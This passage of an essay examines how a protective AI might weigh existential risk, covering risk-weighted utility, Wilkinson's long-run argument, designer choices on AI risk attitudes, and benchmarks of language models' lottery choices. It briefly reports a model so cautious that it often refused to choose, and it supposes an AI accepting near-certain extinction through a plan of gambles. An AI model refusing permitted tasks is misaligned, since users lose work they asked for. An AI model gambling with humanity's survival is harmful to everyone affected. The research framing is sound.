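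With some other risk functions, judging gambles together as one plan can reverse the verdict reached by judging them separately. The function r(p) = p/(2 − p) is also convex, but is less cautious than p² at even odds. If each gamble carries a 6% risk, one gamble scores 0.98, less than the 1 for refusing. A plan of 14 gambles scores 1.01, although humanity has only a 42% chance of surviving it. A plan of 100 scores about 14, with a 0.2% chance of survival. This happens because, under this function, a small departure from certain survival lowers the score sharply, but further risk lowers it less once survival is already unlikely.

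Samuelson's colleague benefits from committing to the highest-scoring plan, but the same commitment would lead the AI to accept almost certain extinction through a series of gambles that it would refuse one at a time. If the AI instead decided each gamble separately and looked ahead, it would refuse them all, at least if it knew which would be the last. Designers who want a risk budget need an AI that keeps to a plan, so they should bind it to a survival target rather than just to the highest-scoring plan.

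### Whether caution survives the long run

Wilkinson proves in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that if a person faces the same independent choice often enough, REU with any continuous risk function will favour repeating the option with the higher expected value. Expected utility theory gives the same result for many curved utility functions. The same choice need not recur, because enough other risky decisions later in life can have the same effect.

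But the number of repetitions needed can be very large. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. The gamble becomes better only after about 2,540 repetitions if utility is the square root of the number cured, and after about 5,060 if utility is logarithmic.

For risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with r(p) = p², Wilkinson gives a figure of 11 repetitions. This can't be right, because 11 gambles have only a 10% chance of curing anyone. The REU formula gives roughly 320,000, which strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion that risk aversion remains a real alternative to maximising expected value.

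Wilkinson also finds that some disagreements between risk aversion and expected value never disappear. If two options have the same expected value, a risk-averse person may prefer the safer one no matter how often the choice recurs. And for any fixed number of later decisions, some stakes are high enough that risk aversion changes what to choose now. Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons, for example, was not one of thousands whose outcomes could average out. Thoma's argument concentrated on small stakes. Wilkinson replies that two theories can agree about almost every choice and still differ about the most important ones. Utilitarianism agrees with Kant's ethics about everyday choices, and that is no reason to reject it.

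People who choose with foresight are more cautious when the stakes are high, and also near the end of their lives, when few decisions remain to offset a loss. Both reasons for caution apply to a decision about existential risk, because the stakes are extremely high and it may be the last decision anyone makes.

The AI's ordinary decisions create background uncertainty that would only partly weaken its caution about extinction, but later decisions matter more if they are also existential gambles. Wilkinson describes a rule under which people predict their own future choices and treat them as part of the background. Suppose an AI with r(p) = p/(2 − p) follows this rule and expects to accept 99 more of the 6% gambles. Accepting today's gamble as well raises its score from 13.7 to 14.2, so expecting to be reckless later leads it to accept a gamble now that it would have refused alone.

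### What designers could set

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán describe two kinds of AI agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, as a personal representative should. Developers choose the risk attitude of an off-the-shelf tool, and users select a tool by its track record, much as they select an investment fund.

The three authors list seven possible arrangements. At one extreme, the AI does whatever it predicts its user would do. A slightly stricter version adds guardrails that exclude unreasonable attitudes. Developers could also provide a default that adjusts partly to the user, settings based on the user's demographic group, or a menu of AIs with different fixed attitudes. They could build an AI whose attitude varies with the stakes and the subject. At the other extreme, developers give one AI the same attitude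 in every situation.

Copying users' attitudes to risk respects people who care about how much risk they run, and not only about the results. But it lets reckless users endanger others, and developers who permit that may share the blame. Always choosing caution isn't obviously right either. The paper objects to Buchak's cautious default because people can also complain when an adviser deprives them of a good chance. Treating this as less serious than a loss, it argues, already assumes a good deal of risk aversion.

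A protective AI can't use most of the seven arrangements, because it has to make a single choice for everyone. The most promising option is an attitude to risk that varies with the stakes and the subject, because it would let the AI take risks when losses are recoverable and be strict about extinction.

An investment example in the paper shows why the distinction matters. In a hypothetical calculation for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, whose worst loss was 14%, and to $892,000 in an aggressive one, whose worst loss was 44%. An investor with enough time can recover from a 44% loss, so the higher return may justify the risk.

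The paper also suggests that an AI could learn from bad results by telling its user how likely the outcome had been and asking whether to keep making such decisions. A protective AI could not do this after an extinction, because nobody would be left to ask. It would have to ask beforehand or after near misses, and people's answers might not be reliable. The paper warns that hypothetical choices often fail to predict real ones, and that different measures of a person's attitude to risk give inconsistent results.

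Scale also creates a political problem. A few companies' models could make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but they may have no such power over an AI, and may not even know why it took the risks it did.

### The measured attitudes of language models

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two language models' choices between lotteries with those of survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models were more risk-averse than the participants, though OpenAI's o1-mini was closer to them. In the Hong Kong and Nanjing data, the models' predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English.

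Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between assets described by their average return and the spread of returns. All twelve were risk-averse, to differing degrees. They ranked the assets consistently and rejected clearly inferior ones, but the strength of their preferences could change when the researchers reordered the options or added an irrelevant third one.

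The most detailed results come from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a certain number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. They varied the certain amount from 5 to 15 and repeated each choice 50 times to find the amount at which each model was indifferent. That amount was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's result counts as risk neutral because the certain amount rose in whole tokens, and a risk-neutral model switches from the gamble to the certain amount between 9 and 10.

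Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value. Earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when they explained their reasoning or saw all the options together, and both conditions make the calculation easier. This may also explain why Buchanan and Foster found more caution, since their models had to answer with a single token.

Most of the newest models also gave very stable answers. When Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the same question, the standard deviation of the indifference point was below 0.04 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. It was 0.31 for Claude Opus 5, and presenting the choices together rather than separately moved that model's indifference point by about 1.5 tokens. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its standard deviation makes it the least stable by this measure.

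Models that answered one question consistently could still change their attitude to risk when the stakes or the recipient changed. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutral to giving up about 8% of the expected value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to 24%. Five of nine models treated gambles differently depending on the recipient, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI. Kimi K3's indifference point was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person.

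A more relevant result for existential risk comes from realistic scenarios in which a low outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. In the cases the researchers tested, models chose cautiously, and rewording the scenario barely changed their choices. Their choices were much less stable when the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a stated threshold gives a model one clear rule, much as expected value does in a simple lottery.

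In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), six models played a card game for chips. The models had different styles of play but won similar shares of hands against copies of themselves. Those styles led to unequal winnings when the models played one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 81% of the hands it entered against copies of itself and 52% in mixed games.

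None of this reveals much about how a superintelligence would treat existential risk. OpenAI's models moved from clear risk aversion to risk neutrality within a few generations, but the trend isn't uniform. Mikaelson and colleagues found Claude Opus 5 more cautious than other leading models, and Opus 5.5 so cautious that it often refused to choose. Developers can also deliberately change a model's attitude to risk through training. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, its choices matched the targets closely.

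Their benchmark also can't distinguish an aversion to risk from a belief that extra tokens are worth less. They warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. Most importantly, every gamble had even odds, whereas a protective AI would mostly consider small chances of catastrophe. As with Buchak's limit on reasonable caution, the weight an AI gives a 50% chance barely constrains the weight it gives a 99% chance, so its designers would have to test it on risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and smaller.
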